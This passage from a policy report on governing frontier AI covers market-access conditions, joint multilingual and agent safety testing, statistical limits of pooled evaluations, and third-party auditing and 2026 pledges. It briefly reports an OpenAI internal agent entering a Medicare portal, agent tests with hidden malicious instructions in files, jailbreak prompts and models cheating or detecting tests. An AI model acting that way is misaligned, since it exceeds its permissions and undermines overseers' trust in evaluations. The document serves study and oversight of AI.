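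Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an earlier and more demanding version in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international body would certify whole countries instead of companies, based on whether each country's regulators held AI developers to an agreed standard. Members would refuse imports from uncertified countries if the goods were made with the help of AI, and could also stop selling those countries specialised AI hardware. They based the proposal partly on civil aviation, where an international organisation checks how well each state supervises its airlines.

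One advantage of certifying countries is that American regulators could legally enter a laboratory in San Francisco and read the records of an internal test, while a foreign tester usually sees only a finished model. But the scheme relies on the home country regulating its developers, and LaForge and Orr complain that the United States has not meaningfully done so. A strict certifier would therefore have to fail the United States, and members would have to block a large share of American goods, because so many companies now use AI. That would be so expensive that the threat is hard to believe. LaForge and Orr's narrower condition, which applies to the models themselves, would be easier to carry out.

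Even the narrower version could fail in several ways. The first is that developers could leave the coalition's markets. Suppose the coalition provides a quarter of a company's revenue, and testing delays one launch a year by a month. The delay costs at most a quarter of one month's revenue, or about 2 per cent of the annual total, and probably much less, because customers keep paying for the older model. Leaving would cost 25 per cent, so a developer should accept the delay.

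The proportions would be the same in a small country, but some costs don't shrink with the market. A developer needs lawyers, staff to support the testers, and perhaps changes to the model, whether it sells to one million people or one billion. These fixed costs are the best argument for combining markets. The demands most likely to drive a company away are therefore those that are just as burdensome in a small market, such as handing over weights or redesigning a model that sells well everywhere else.

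A company could also stay in the coalition's market but release new models there last or sell a weaker version. Businesses in member countries would lose productivity, and hospitals and power companies there might have to wait for tools that find flaws in their software while attackers elsewhere already had them.

American retaliation is a bigger danger. Washington could respond with tariffs, pressure over defence, or by withholding the models, as in the June order against Anthropic. A coalition that threatens to keep American models out is therefore threatening something the US government has already shown it can do to the coalition. Orders like this could also conflict with EU law. If the Commission demanded a model's weights while an American order prohibited their export, the developer would have to break one law or the other, and might decide that an EU fine of 3 per cent was cheaper.

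Members may defect too. Each government would gain by quietly exempting a developer in return for a data centre or early access while the others held firm. Countries outside the coalition would benefit from any repairs to the models without accepting the delay. The EU has a partial solution, because its regulations apply directly in every member state and no single government can waive them. India, Japan and Brazil have no such arrangement with each other. Trager and colleagues' plan deals with defection better, because it would punish a defector through trade.

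Finally, a condition on sales doesn't affect a model that nobody is trying to sell, such as the agent in the Medicare portal, which was an internal prototype. Open models are also a problem. Arab48 notes that a developer that publishes its weights is still subject to the EU's systemic-risk duties, but a company with no European business has little to lose from a fine, and people can keep copying the model after the company withdraws the original.

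The coalition could use access to its markets as leverage over a developer's internal work, for instance by requiring any company that wants to sell chatbots there to have its internal tests audited. This would probably have covered OpenAI in the Medicare case, but it would not cover a company that stayed out of those markets.

### Leicht's case for giving up on steering

Anton Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that the whole approach is a mistake. He says middle powers can do little to influence how American and Chinese companies develop frontier models, and that trying to uses up time and goodwill they need to protect themselves. He is addressing people who work on AI safety, but his argument applies just as well to governments.

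Developers can't easily build a separate model for Europe, so the conditions that a law like the AI Act sets for entering the market become conditions on development too. This is his answer to the objection that such a law only regulates market entry. He thinks the law was meant to have this effect, and that the United States will resist it for that reason.

Though critical of the EU, he considers the rules on general-purpose models the strongest part of the Act and the Code's safety chapter an effective way of applying them. But when a rule starts to hurt a developer, the developer can turn to the US administration, and he expects the EU to back down. Much of what remains is disclosure, and he isn't sure how much that adds to what California's law already requires.

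Leicht argues that the EU's data protection law spread abroad because officials wrote it while few politicians were paying attention, and companies had built their systems around it before anyone organised against it. AI, by contrast, is now among the most prominent issues in politics. The US government watches for foreign rules on American technology companies, and European governments fear retaliation. Leicht doesn't expect a Democratic president to welcome such rules either.

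He also thinks the effort does harm. A middle power has limited influence in Washington, and any it uses on frontier regulation is unavailable for its own economy or security. In the United States, opponents can dismiss safety rules as a European import. People who could advise their governments on fraud, cyber attacks and jobs lose credibility by appearing to put a global mission ahead of the national interest.

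Leicht thinks these countries should prepare for AI's effects instead. Criminals may target their wealthy and poorly defended populations first, so these countries should develop defensive technology quickly. Their economies are also more exposed. If AI moves income from workers to companies in California, the American government can tax those companies and redistribute the money, but a middle power mostly can't. He also worries that countries that feel threatened could start conflicts or try to stop AI development by disrupting the chip supply. He allows that a middle power could influence development later, after it has become strong by pursuing its own interests.

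This argument is serious, and some events in 2026 support it. A White House request interrupted British testing. The Medicare portal needed better security regardless of what anyone did about OpenAI. The Commission had its new powers for four months without announcing that it had used them to test a frontier model.

### The replies

Schwab and colleagues answer that nobody has recorded enough about these countries' laws to show that the approach fails. Their results partly support this. If 17 of the countries have never required a developer to test anything, they can't be examples of such a requirement failing. But Leicht could argue from the same result that these governments haven't tried because they expect to lose.

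Schwab and colleagues attribute to Iradukunda the optimistic view that the Code's safety measures will spread beyond Europe because they apply to the model itself. On this view, a developer that has to make a model safer for Europe will usually find it cheaper to sell the safer model everywhere. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) supports the premise that the measures apply to models, since the chapter covers models and leaves out the systems that people build on them.

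Schwab and colleagues also report Christoph's counterargument that a company can sell an identical model everywhere and give the extra paperwork only to its European customers, which costs little once it has built the model. Whether he is right probably depends on the rule. A company can limit a risk report to Europe, but a change to the model's training affects the model everywhere it is sold. Changes to filters fall in between, because a developer can switch them on for only some customers.

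Developers have also been more cooperative than one might expect from Leicht's argument. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, file incident reports and answered the August questions. But all of that placed little burden on them, and Leicht's prediction is about enforcement that does burden developers, so the autumn's exchanges are almost no evidence for or against it.

Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU hopes for more progress on a global agreement now that the Democrats, helped by voters' concerns about AI and data centres, have won both chambers of Congress. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen expects progress to take time. Trump still controls the executive branch, which issued the June order and the September request, so the elections may do little to improve access in the near term.

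Another problem with treating testing and preparation as alternatives is that testing can help a government prepare. A government that wants to protect its hospitals needs to know what attackers will soon be able to do, and tests of closed models can give it several months' notice, even if it doesn't try to change those models. Leicht's point about limited staff and money still applies, but it is a better argument against trying to control developers than against learning what their models can do.

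### What would settle the argument

The most useful evidence would come from a demand that a developer had a strong reason to resist. For example, the Commission could request the weights of a leading American model under Article 92. If the Commission obtained the weights and finished the evaluation despite US government objections, Leicht's main prediction would have failed its first proper test. If it dropped the demand after a tariff threat, the prediction would have held for the most powerful market outside the frontier, and smaller markets would be unlikely to do better.

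After an evaluation finds a fault, testers could also compare the European and American versions of the model to see whether the developer has fixed the fault everywhere, only in Europe, or not at all. Launch dates would give an early sign of developers withdrawing from the European market. A steady delay of a few weeks after the American launch would suggest that developers accept testing, while a growing number of models never released in Europe would suggest that they don't.

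The main test for LaForge and Orr's coalition is whether a member outside the EU keeps the condition when the United States offers it an exemption or a trade deal. Endorsements are weak evidence that a member would do so, because signing a statement requires almost no sacrifice. More than 30 political leaders have already backed closer coordination and an international AI agency, but none of them has had to keep a popular model off the market.

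None of this would show that the money was well spent. Leicht's claim is partly about what else these countries could do with it, and nobody seems to have compared the options. A government could start by checking its own records to see how many of the past year's serious incidents better patching would have prevented, and how many required a change to the model or the developer's conduct.

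## Joint testing and shared methods

An institute with a small budget and no legal power over developers can still divide the work of testing with others. Ten members of an international network have done this since late 2024, testing the same models in up to ten languages, and have learned at least as much about how to test models as about the models themselves.

### The Network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The new name, shortened to NAAIMES, refers instead to "measurement, evaluation and science". All ten founding members stayed, and Britain became the coordinator. The UK government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities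 and the pace of AI development. The American and British institutes had already removed "safety" from their own names.

Network members agree on how to test, run exercises together and publish what they learn, but their publications are only advisory. A developer can decline to hand over a model, a member can ignore the recommended methods, and no model has to pass a Network test before release.

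Advice can become binding if a government writes it into law. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) explains that most technical standards are voluntary until a regulation refers to them. The main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, give national delegations equal votes, typically revise a standard every five years, and charge for access to most of them. Five years is far too slow for models whose abilities double in months. The paper rates a group of like-minded governments, similar to the Network's membership, high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, and gives a body open to all countries the opposite ratings. The low rating for legitimacy seems fair, because the Network has one African member, none from Latin America or South Asia, and does not include China.

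By February 2026 the members had agreed on a list of largely uncontroversial principles, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should state their purpose, publish their methods, report their uncertainty and consider different languages and cultures. The members had not settled what to test first when money is short, what to keep secret, or how to test a whole product instead of the model inside it.

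### Three exercises

The Network has published three joint exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in all three and finds that the pilot's report names only the three lead institutes. The pilot's report gives results for Swahili and Yoruba, but there is no record that any African institution helped to analyse them.

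The two later exercises are better documented. The second also had a cybersecurity strand, which the table leaves out.

| Exercise | Models | Test material | Who ran the models | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards across languages, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both open | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia | One run per language |
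| Agents: data leaks and fraud, July 2025 | One closed and one open, unnamed | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | One run per language |
| Agents: cybersecurity, July 2025 | Two open, unnamed | 119 hacking tasks | UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia | Ten attempts per task |

In the language exercise, the institutes tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages, such as Farsi. As Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, people and machines translated English prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore ran the prompts and used a third model to grade the replies. People fluent in each language then graded the same replies, and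 their grades were used when they differed from the model's.

The human graders accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's replies and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Every language came within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of English. The models were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model handled only about half of them safely. On privacy, English did worse than the best other language, by about 8 per cent for one model and 14 per cent for the other.

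The next exercise moved from chat to agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the Singapore-led part, in which agents had simulated tools and three kinds of task. In the first, the user asked for something plainly harmful. In the second, the user's request was innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. The third was ordinary work that was easy to do carelessly, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password.

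The closed model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the open one 23 per cent. Not all the failures involved dangerous behaviour, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or couldn't work its tools. In English, about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks ended that way. Singapore and South Korea returned to the accidental leaks in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), testing agents on 12 routine office and web tasks.

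Britain led the cybersecurity part. Three institutes tested two models, which the report calls E and F, on 79 tasks from the Intercode benchmark and 40 harder tasks from Cybench. Model E solved 67.5 per cent of the Intercode tasks and Model F 56.5 per cent. On Cybench they solved 10.5 and 8.2 per cent. The institutes then changed one setting at a time to see which ones affected the results.

### One model, several scores

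Even a single report can contain two different scores for the same model. In the agent exercise, the closed model's English pass rate is 57.1 per cent in the Canadian team's chapter on Farsi and 60 per cent in the French team's chapter, a gap of four or five tasks out of 156. One team may have left out tasks that the graders had marked as impossible to assess, but the report doesn't explain the difference.

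Larger differences came from the settings. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's Intercode score by about 39 per cent, because the agent tried more approaches and fewer of them worked. The change barely affected Model F, probably because two other settings already limited its word choices. South Korea tried eleven temperatures on the closed model from the fraud tests and found no significant difference. A team that had tested only one of these models could easily have drawn the wrong general conclusion. The report's closing summary mistakenly attributes Model E's decline to Model F.

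In the cybersecurity tests, doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no further successes for either model, although Model E hit the lower limit in about 81 per cent of its failed Cybench attempts. It was mostly repeating itself without making progress. Mythos Preview, by contrast, was still improving near 100 million tokens in UK AISI's 2026 tests. So an institute can't assume that the right token budget for one generation of models will suit the next.

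Some failures were due mainly to faults in the test environment. One Intercode task gave the wrong name for the file the agent had to open ("encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py"), and four of ten attempts failed because of it. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40 per cent of Model F's failures and 13 per cent of Model E's. The agents could often have worked around the faults, so not every such failure should be excused, but the faults probably lowered the scores.

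Automated graders also introduce errors. In the chat exercise, the grading model's grades differed from human graders' on 18.9 per cent of Japanese replies and 15 per cent of Telugu ones. These disagreement rates are as large as the gaps between languages that the institutes were trying to measure. Typically, a reply opened with a warning and then gave the harmful advice, and the grading model based its grade on the warning alone. In one example, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named man's hair, and the tested model explained what the sample needed and suggested seeing a lawyer. The grading model accepted this reply, although the human grader did not.

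Grading agents was harder still. One automated grader disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Both were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than the humans. An institute therefore can't fix the problem by subtracting a standard amount from every score.

Translating tests for agents can introduce errors before the model runs. Agents use tools written in code, so translators had to decide which parts of the code a Korean or Farsi programmer would write in their own language. Sometimes they changed a name in the task but not in the tool, which broke the tool.

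The design of the cybersecurity tests also makes it hard to isolate differences between institutes. The teams first ran a common baseline, then each varied different settings. Their statistical model accounts for tokens, tools, prompts, temperature and the difficulty of each task, but not for which institute ran the test. If one team's computers were slightly faulty, the fault could be mistaken for an effect of the settings that team varied.

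### The guidance and the software

In July 2026 the members published their first common guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. It separates consistent scoring from consistent prompting, which people tend to lump together as "comparability". Under the guidance, evaluators should always score answers with the same criteria and graders. They should also keep the prompt constant when they want to find out how that prompt performs, but they may have to write a different prompt for each model to find out the most it can do.

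That second freedom tempts evaluators to keep adjusting the prompt until the score looks right. To counter this, the guidance splits the test questions into three groups. Evaluators explore with a handful, adjust their methods on 70 to 80 per cent, and keep the remaining 20 to 30 per cent unseen until the final run. This is sound practice, but it leaves fewer questions for the final score: between 31 and 47 of the 156 tasks in the agent exercise, if applied there. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a large set of questions needs a smaller share for tuning.

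Evaluators should record the exact model version, the company hosting it, the settings and the full logs. The host matters because providers sometimes run the same model in a compressed form or limit how much text it can process at once. Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, so the guidance recommends repeated trials. It also recommends checking automated grades against human ones and reading transcripts for signs that a model cheated or detected that it was being tested.

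More surprisingly, the document doesn't cover tests of safeguards, agents, a model's tendency to misbehave, or how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. The language exercise tested safeguards and the next one tested agents, so the Network's first guidance covers neither of its own two main exercises. Many of the practices would carry over to agents, as the document says, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) promises further work on them. The document also has no separate section on translation.

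It is also unclear how much of this a small institute could skip. NAAIMES leaves open which steps evaluators with little money should prioritize. In a separate post, France's institute suggests first identifying the decision the test will inform, then starting with a light test and going deeper only if it finds a signal.

UK AISI's Inspect software standardises how tests are run. It sends tasks to a model, gives the model its tools, handles errors and records what happened. Developers' systems use different formats for messages and tool calls, and in the cybersecurity exercise UK AISI suggested code to translate them all into Inspect's format. An institute that uses Inspect doesn't have to write its own testing software and risk adding its own mistakes, and another institute can rerun the test. The chat exercise and the tests of leaks and fraud used Moonshot, Singapore's equivalent.

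With either program, institutes still have to make the decisions that caused most of the problems above. Two institutes can run the same Inspect test with different token limits, prompts and graders, and get different scores. But if both keep their logs, someone can at least use them to find out why the scores differ.

### What pooling can prove

Suppose an institute runs a model 30 times and it never does the forbidden thing. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 30 clean runs is (1 − *p*)^30. Setting that chance at 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives 9.5 per cent. So the institute can say, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the model fails less than about one time in ten. After 300 clean runs the same calculation gives just under 1 per cent. Ten institutes with 30 runs each could therefore rule out a failure rate that none of them could rule out alone. (For a quick estimate,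 divide 3 by the number of runs.)

This matters most for rare failures. If a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of runs, a team doing 30 runs has a 26 per cent chance of seeing it, and a team doing 300 has a 95 per cent chance. In UK AISI's July 2026 runs, five models took no unsanctioned action in a combined 44 runs, about nine each. Nine runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28 per cent.

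The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but in joint tests they often are not. If ten institutes each run the same 30 tasks, and the task alone determines whether the model fails, their 300 runs provide no more evidence than 30 would, and the bound stays at 9.5 per cent.

Real tests fall between these extremes. A common correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per task and *ρ* measures how closely runs of the same task agree. With ten runs per task and a *ρ* of 0.5, 300 runs are equivalent to about 55 independent runs, which gives a bound of roughly 5 per cent.

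The cybersecurity exercise suggests that the correlation is large. On Intercode, Model E's ten attempts all ended the same way on 40 of the 79 tasks, and Model F's did on 34. Seah and colleagues also found that uncertainty stopped falling after about five attempts. Ten institutes would probably learn more by writing new tasks than by rerunning each other's.

The runs also have to share the settings that affect the result. If half the institutes leave the developer's filters on, their 150 runs provide little evidence about the model without filters, and the bound from the rest is 2 per cent. But copying every detail risks repeating the same error, because ten institutes using the task with the wrong file name would all have recorded the same false failures. The safest arrangement is probably for the institutes to agree on the question and the scoring while each team checks its own test environment.

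Finally, a pooled result describes an average. If ten institutes each do 30 runs in their own language without a failure, the average failure rate is below about 1 per cent, but the rate in one of those languages, such as Swahili, could still be nearly 10 per cent.

### What local testers notice

The best argument for including local testers is the mistakes they caught. One prompt in the language exercise treated copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as a breach of copyright. The Canadian team, which was judging Cantonese replies by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired there in 2016, so a model that helped with the request would have done nothing wrong. The team also found that machine translation into Cantonese kept drifting into Mandarin, which a Cantonese reader notices immediately.

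Refusals also differ by language. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, models often avoided a blunt no, which would be impolite, and steered the user towards something lawful. A program that counted phrases like "I can't help with that" would miss many of these refusals.

The Farsi results from the agent exercise show most clearly how a score alone can mislead. On tasks about leaking data, the open model scored 8 points better in Farsi than in English, which suggested that it was safer in Farsi. But when the Canadian testers read the transcripts, they found many more failed tool calls in Farsi. Often an agent had started on something harmful and only partly finished it. The testers concluded that the model was less able to follow malicious instructions in Farsi, not more careful, and they expect models to become less safe in the language as their Farsi improves.

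Adan and colleagues cite research showing that models produce more harmful content in languages with little training data, and that standard safety tests rarely check for it. The joint exercises only partly support the finding about harmful content. In the chat exercise, safeguards were also weaker in Mandarin and Japanese, which have plenty of data, and the agent exercise found no consistent pattern across languages. Automated graders did worst on agents working in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The Swahili grader had disagreed with people less than 5 per cent of the time in the chat exercise, so a grader that works for chat may not work for agents.

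Local testing has limits as well. Most languages in the chat exercise had few human graders, and some graders changed their judgment when they saw the same reply again. A translated test can mislead even when local people run it. AfroBench, an African-led benchmark, covers 64 African languages but adapts many of its tasks from English, which makes it hard to tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a poor translation.

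### Who runs the model

Adan and colleagues found that in all three exercises, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's role grew from grading Swahili replies to writing ten new fraud tasks, covering subjects such as phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran those tasks and scored them by its own method. There is no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise.

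Adan and colleagues worry that a country can contribute year after year without becoming able to test anything by itself. When the next model appears, Kenya will have its tasks but may be unable to run them. They want each participant to lead at least one part of an exercise, with its own access to the models and the right to publish and reuse the work.

This point can be overstated. Canada, a rich country, had much the same role as Kenya, and the records can't show whether either country chose it. Having one team run everything also removes many of the differences in settings that make scores hard to compare. Both models in the language exercise were open, and the test questions were published through Moonshot, so Kenya can repeat that test without anyone's permission. The need for computing power and engineers is a real obstacle, but a new rule about leadership would not remove it.

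Running tests centrally has its own drawback, because nobody else can find the central team's errors. Separate runs, like those by Japan and Australia in the language exercise, remedy this with little extra work. One institute runs every test under a single set-up, and a few others repeat some of the tests on their own machines.

### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies promised to build on this work in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards, tools and methods. They gave priority to cyber attacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They also recognised that the Network can help make methods and results more comparable and easier for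 countries in different regions to use.

The signatories' most concrete promise is to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. The repository "could encompass" attack protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. A supply of good tests would help a small institute more than most grants would. But the text does not specify a host, budget or deadline.

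A public repository also lets developers train their models on the test questions, even by accident. NAAIMES suggests keeping questions or answers private to prevent this, and Canada's institute argues for withholding sensitive material such as data on biological weapons and details of jailbreaks. The repository may therefore work better for methods and old results than for the most important tests, which institutes would have to share privately.

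The declaration adds little on access. Developers agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company that already gives UK AISI a few days with each model could continue without changing anything. Developers also promise to maintain a way of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. This promise goes further because it covers the stage at which OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal.

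The governments that signed the declaration are Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere. BetaKit reports that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. It adds that the declaration is open to new endorsements and that nobody has explained how it will be enforced.

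Of the Network's ten members, only Britain, Canada, France and Japan are on the list. It omits Singapore, which led most of the multilingual work and maintains one of the two main testing programs.

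## Private auditors and national accreditation

A government can help check frontier developers without testing models itself. It can host private auditors, accredit them as competent, or pay them and use their findings. This suits a country that has good accountants, lawyers and security testers but no cyber range. But neither accreditation nor a contract with an auditor obliges a foreign developer to give the auditor access.

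### From the standard to the reader

Suppose a British insurer is deciding whether to cover a hospital that uses an American model. Somebody first has to write a standard for how a well-run developer operates, including, for example, how soon its staff read the logs of agents under test. A national accreditation body then checks that an auditing firm has the skill and independence to apply the standard. The firm examines the developer, gives it a chance to correct factual errors, and writes a report. The insurer reads the public version and sets its premium.

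The accreditation body vouches for the auditor and never examines the AI company, so an accredited auditor working from a weak standard can still issue a clean report that is worthless.

A non-frontier country has the most control over accrediting audit firms on its own soil and over the people who use audit reports. Its ministries can refuse to buy unaudited models, often through ordinary contract terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends including audits in public procurement requirements and expects insurers to offer better terms to businesses that use audited models.

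The standard is currently the weakest part. The paper finds no generally accepted criteria for frontier AI that are detailed enough to audit against. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group set up to professionalise this work, recommends a first standard called AEF-1, but its rules are mostly about how evaluators work. For example, evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, and their pay can't depend on the result.

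### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* narrows the usual definition of an audit by requiring the auditor to have deep, secure access to non-public information. A test through the public interface therefore doesn't count, however good it is. Several of the paper's 48 contributors work for organisations that do this kind of assessment, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations could benefit from the larger role the paper recommends for private auditors.

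The paper recommends that auditors examine the whole company. An auditor who examines only the flagship product might correctly find that it is well controlled but miss an internal version with wider permissions and fewer safeguards. An audit of only OpenAI's public products could have missed the Medicare agent.

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

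| Level | Access and evidence | What the auditor still takes on trust | Rough cost | Feasible (estimate of January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, with filters on or off; written reasoning; some internal documents and interviews | Most of the company's statements | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access; samples of logs; computing and decision records; interviews across the company; reruns of some internal tests | That the samples are typical and the company is not deceiving anyone | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
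| AAL-3, high | Years; weights, training data and continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several separate teams | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

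The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-4 is intended partly for agreements between the United States and China. The later dates assume heavy investment, and the paper calls its cost estimates very uncertain.

If the lower prices are accurate, a modest budget could cover them. Canada's institute has about $7.3 million a year, which would buy 12 to 24 audits at AAL-1, or about seven at the lowest price for AAL-2. But the developer has to agree to each audit, and a company with billions in revenue may not be interested in a foreign government's money.

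A first-level audit also supports only a cautious conclusion. The paper's example is an audit that, after three weeks, found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyber attacks. A busy minister could easily take this to mean that the company's systems are safe, but the finding doesn't cover other models, other dangers or anything the company hid.

Some of the most useful auditing needs no computing power. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its models. METR criticized the sample size and the wording and coarseness of the questions, and said that it is generally hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. A competent statistician in a non-frontier country such as Kenya could make the same objections, given the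 same documents.

### Practice before the 2026 pledges

*Frontier AI Auditing* found other weaknesses in outside evaluation as of December 2025, besides limited access. Evaluators usually tested a model once, under a confidential contract, and could not test it again when the company updated it. Some developers' published safety documents mentioned outside evaluators without naming them. Few assessments looked at safety culture or at how a company made its decisions.

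The paper is a little inconsistent about whether any of this was auditing. It says frontier AI auditing, as it defines the term, did not yet exist, but it counts METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report, on sabotage risk, among the first AAL-1 audits.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm claims about capabilities and safeguards, or add evidence on them. Assessments of that kind would not have examined how OpenAI confined its own agents.

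### Which tests to leave to private firms

Merlin Stein and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes, mostly from other high-risk industries, to determine which checks public bodies should carry out themselves. Their answer depends on how dangerous the technology is, how sensitive the information the auditor must see is, and how much it costs to check a developer's claims. They want public bodies directly involved in safety-critical tests, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. Private firms under public oversight could handle black-box tests and audits of governance and security.

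A public laboratory, or a specialist firm working under one, should test whether a model helps an amateur to make a biological weapon, for three reasons. The potential harm is enormous. The testers need a version of the model without safeguards, and their questions and answer key may be dangerous to publish. Checking is also expensive, because a good score on biology questions doesn't establish that a model could help a non-expert build anything. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports a suggestion by Righetti that a randomised trial with non-experts would be more convincing. A small country without a suitable public laboratory would do better to rely on an ally's results than to license a private company to hold the answer key.

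Private auditors can run routine benchmarks, such as a test of how accurately a model summarises tax rules in Portuguese. Mistakes matter, but they are unlikely to kill thousands of people. The auditor needs only the ordinary interface, and a second firm can repeat the test in an afternoon if the first result looks odd. The government's role is to make sure that someone repeats a sample of these tests.

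*Frontier AI Auditing* divides the work similarly, but for different reasons. It argues that most governments can't hire experts or adapt their methods fast enough, and that no single institution should hold all the power over AI oversight. Governments would set minimum requirements, supervise the auditors and punish negligent ones. UK AISI, however, has been able to hire experts, and private firms don't solve the shortage, since they recruit from the same small group.

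### Britain's assurance roadmap

Britain has taken some steps towards treating AI auditing as an industry. In 2025 the government published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance, which aims to professionalise the market and encourage new methods. It came with an £11 million innovation fund, about a sixth of UK AISI's annual budget.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the sector supports 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy, and that the roadmap puts its potential at nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. If the two figures measure the same thing, the sector would have to grow by about 80 per cent a year for five years. The 2030 figure is an ambition rather than a forecast, and most of the work would probably involve ordinary businesses' use of AI, while only a small part would involve frontier developers.

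Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose adding an accreditation scheme. UK AISI would help set requirements for firms that evaluate models for critical infrastructure, where the government may want a domestic supplier. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) would then certify the firms that met them. Certification would give public buyers a list of suppliers and give firms a mark of quality to show private customers. UK AISI's free Inspect software would keep the cost of entry down. Cavanaugh and Camilleri make this proposal personally, and they accept that ministers would first have to widen UK AISI's remit.

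Scholefield and colleagues quote a 2024 warning from UK AISI that evaluations could not yet "act as a 'certification' function" for the safety of a system. The UKAS scheme avoids this problem because its certificate would apply to the firm, not the model. A hospital manager who sees an official logo on a report may not notice that the certificate covers only the firm.

Setting the requirements would also be hard, because a rule that firms must use a particular test would be out of date almost immediately. OpenAI's models solved one test the first time it was used, though it had taken five months to design. UKAS might do better to examine skill directly, for example by giving each applicant an open model with a planted fault and seeing who finds it.

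### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators work on the developer's premises with roughly an employee's access, and can observe a model during training and ask staff about their decisions. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting company Accenture as a partner, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

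The White House accord followed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, though Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Declaration six weeks later. Each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all three.

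The accord is one page long and leaves most practical questions open. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it creates no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to set standards, so they will write the rules for their own audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump called the approach "self-policing".

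Foreign firms appear to be eligible. The clause on outside auditors, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), calls for "an independent external auditor or evaluator" and mentions no nationality. In November, OpenAI chose Apollo Research, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri count as part of the British assurance sector, as one of four embedded assessors. OpenAI presents its agreements with the four as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. The quoted clauses give foreign governments no right to choose an auditor or see a report.

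| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Faculty (Accenture) | Models, alignment and safeguards | Access comparable to an employee's; no reporting standard when announced |
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six researchers with company laptops and office space; METR publishes its own findings |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | Six people for four months; two public reports |
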